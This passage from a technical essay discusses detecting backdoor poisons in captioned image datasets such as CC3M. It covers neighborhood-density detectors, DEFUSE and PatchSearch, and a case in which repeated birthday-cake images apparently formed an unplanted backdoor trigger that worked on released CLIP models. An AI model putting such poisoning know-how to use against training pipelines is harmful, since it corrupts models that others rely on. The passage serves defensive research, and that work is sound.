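where dist is the distance from an image to its *k*-th nearest neighbor, and the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbors *o* of *q*. An image in a neighborhood of even density scores about 1. If its 16th neighbor is at a distance of 0.6 and those neighbors have their own 16th neighbors at 0.3, it scores 2. Such detectors can clean CC3M's captioned images in 15 minutes on four high-end processors, with nearly perfect detection.

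This method deletes isolated images, whereas deduplication deletes images with close neighbors, so one might catch a poison that the other misses. But the method may not work on encoders trained without captions. *DEFUSE* states that backdoored images do not have sparse neighborhoods in such encoders, which fits Saha and colleagues' observation that their poisoned encoder places patched images close together. The DEFUSE detector uses an image generator to reconstruct each image from the encoder's vector, and flags images whose reconstruction shows something else. Like PatchSearch, it requires a trained encoder.

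### The birthday cakes in CC3M

When Huang and colleagues ran their detectors on CC3M without adding any poisons, they found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. It came from 798 images, about 0.03% of the dataset, with similar content and the same caption, "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They recovered a trigger pattern from these images and used it successfully on their own CLIP model and on one that the OpenCLIP project had released.

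The case suggests that repetition alone can create a backdoor, but it is unclear whether deduplication would have prevented this one, since Huang and colleagues do not appear to have checked the images with a copy detector. The caption reads like the title of a stock series in which the artist changes only the number. If it is, the images would resemble MONET's quotation cards, and a filter would probably reduce most of them to a few pictures even at 0.75. If they are separate photographs of different cakes, SSCD would not match them as copies, and the backdoor would probably remain.

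The way the researchers found the images favors the second reading only if the detector compares each image with the whole dataset. The 798 near-identical images should then be close neighbors, not isolated points. But a random sample of 2,000 images from the 2.3 million that Huang and colleagues could still download would contain, on average, fewer than one of the cakes, so a cake would look isolated even if it had hundreds of copies elsewhere.

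A dataset team could settle the question by computing SSCD descriptors for the images still online. The full set has 318,003 pairs, and if only about one in 800 matched at random, chains of matches would start to merge the cakes into a large component. The captions are identical, so a builder of captioned datasets could also have found the group with a text search. That method would not work for the training data of self-supervised encoders like DINOv2, which train on images without captions.
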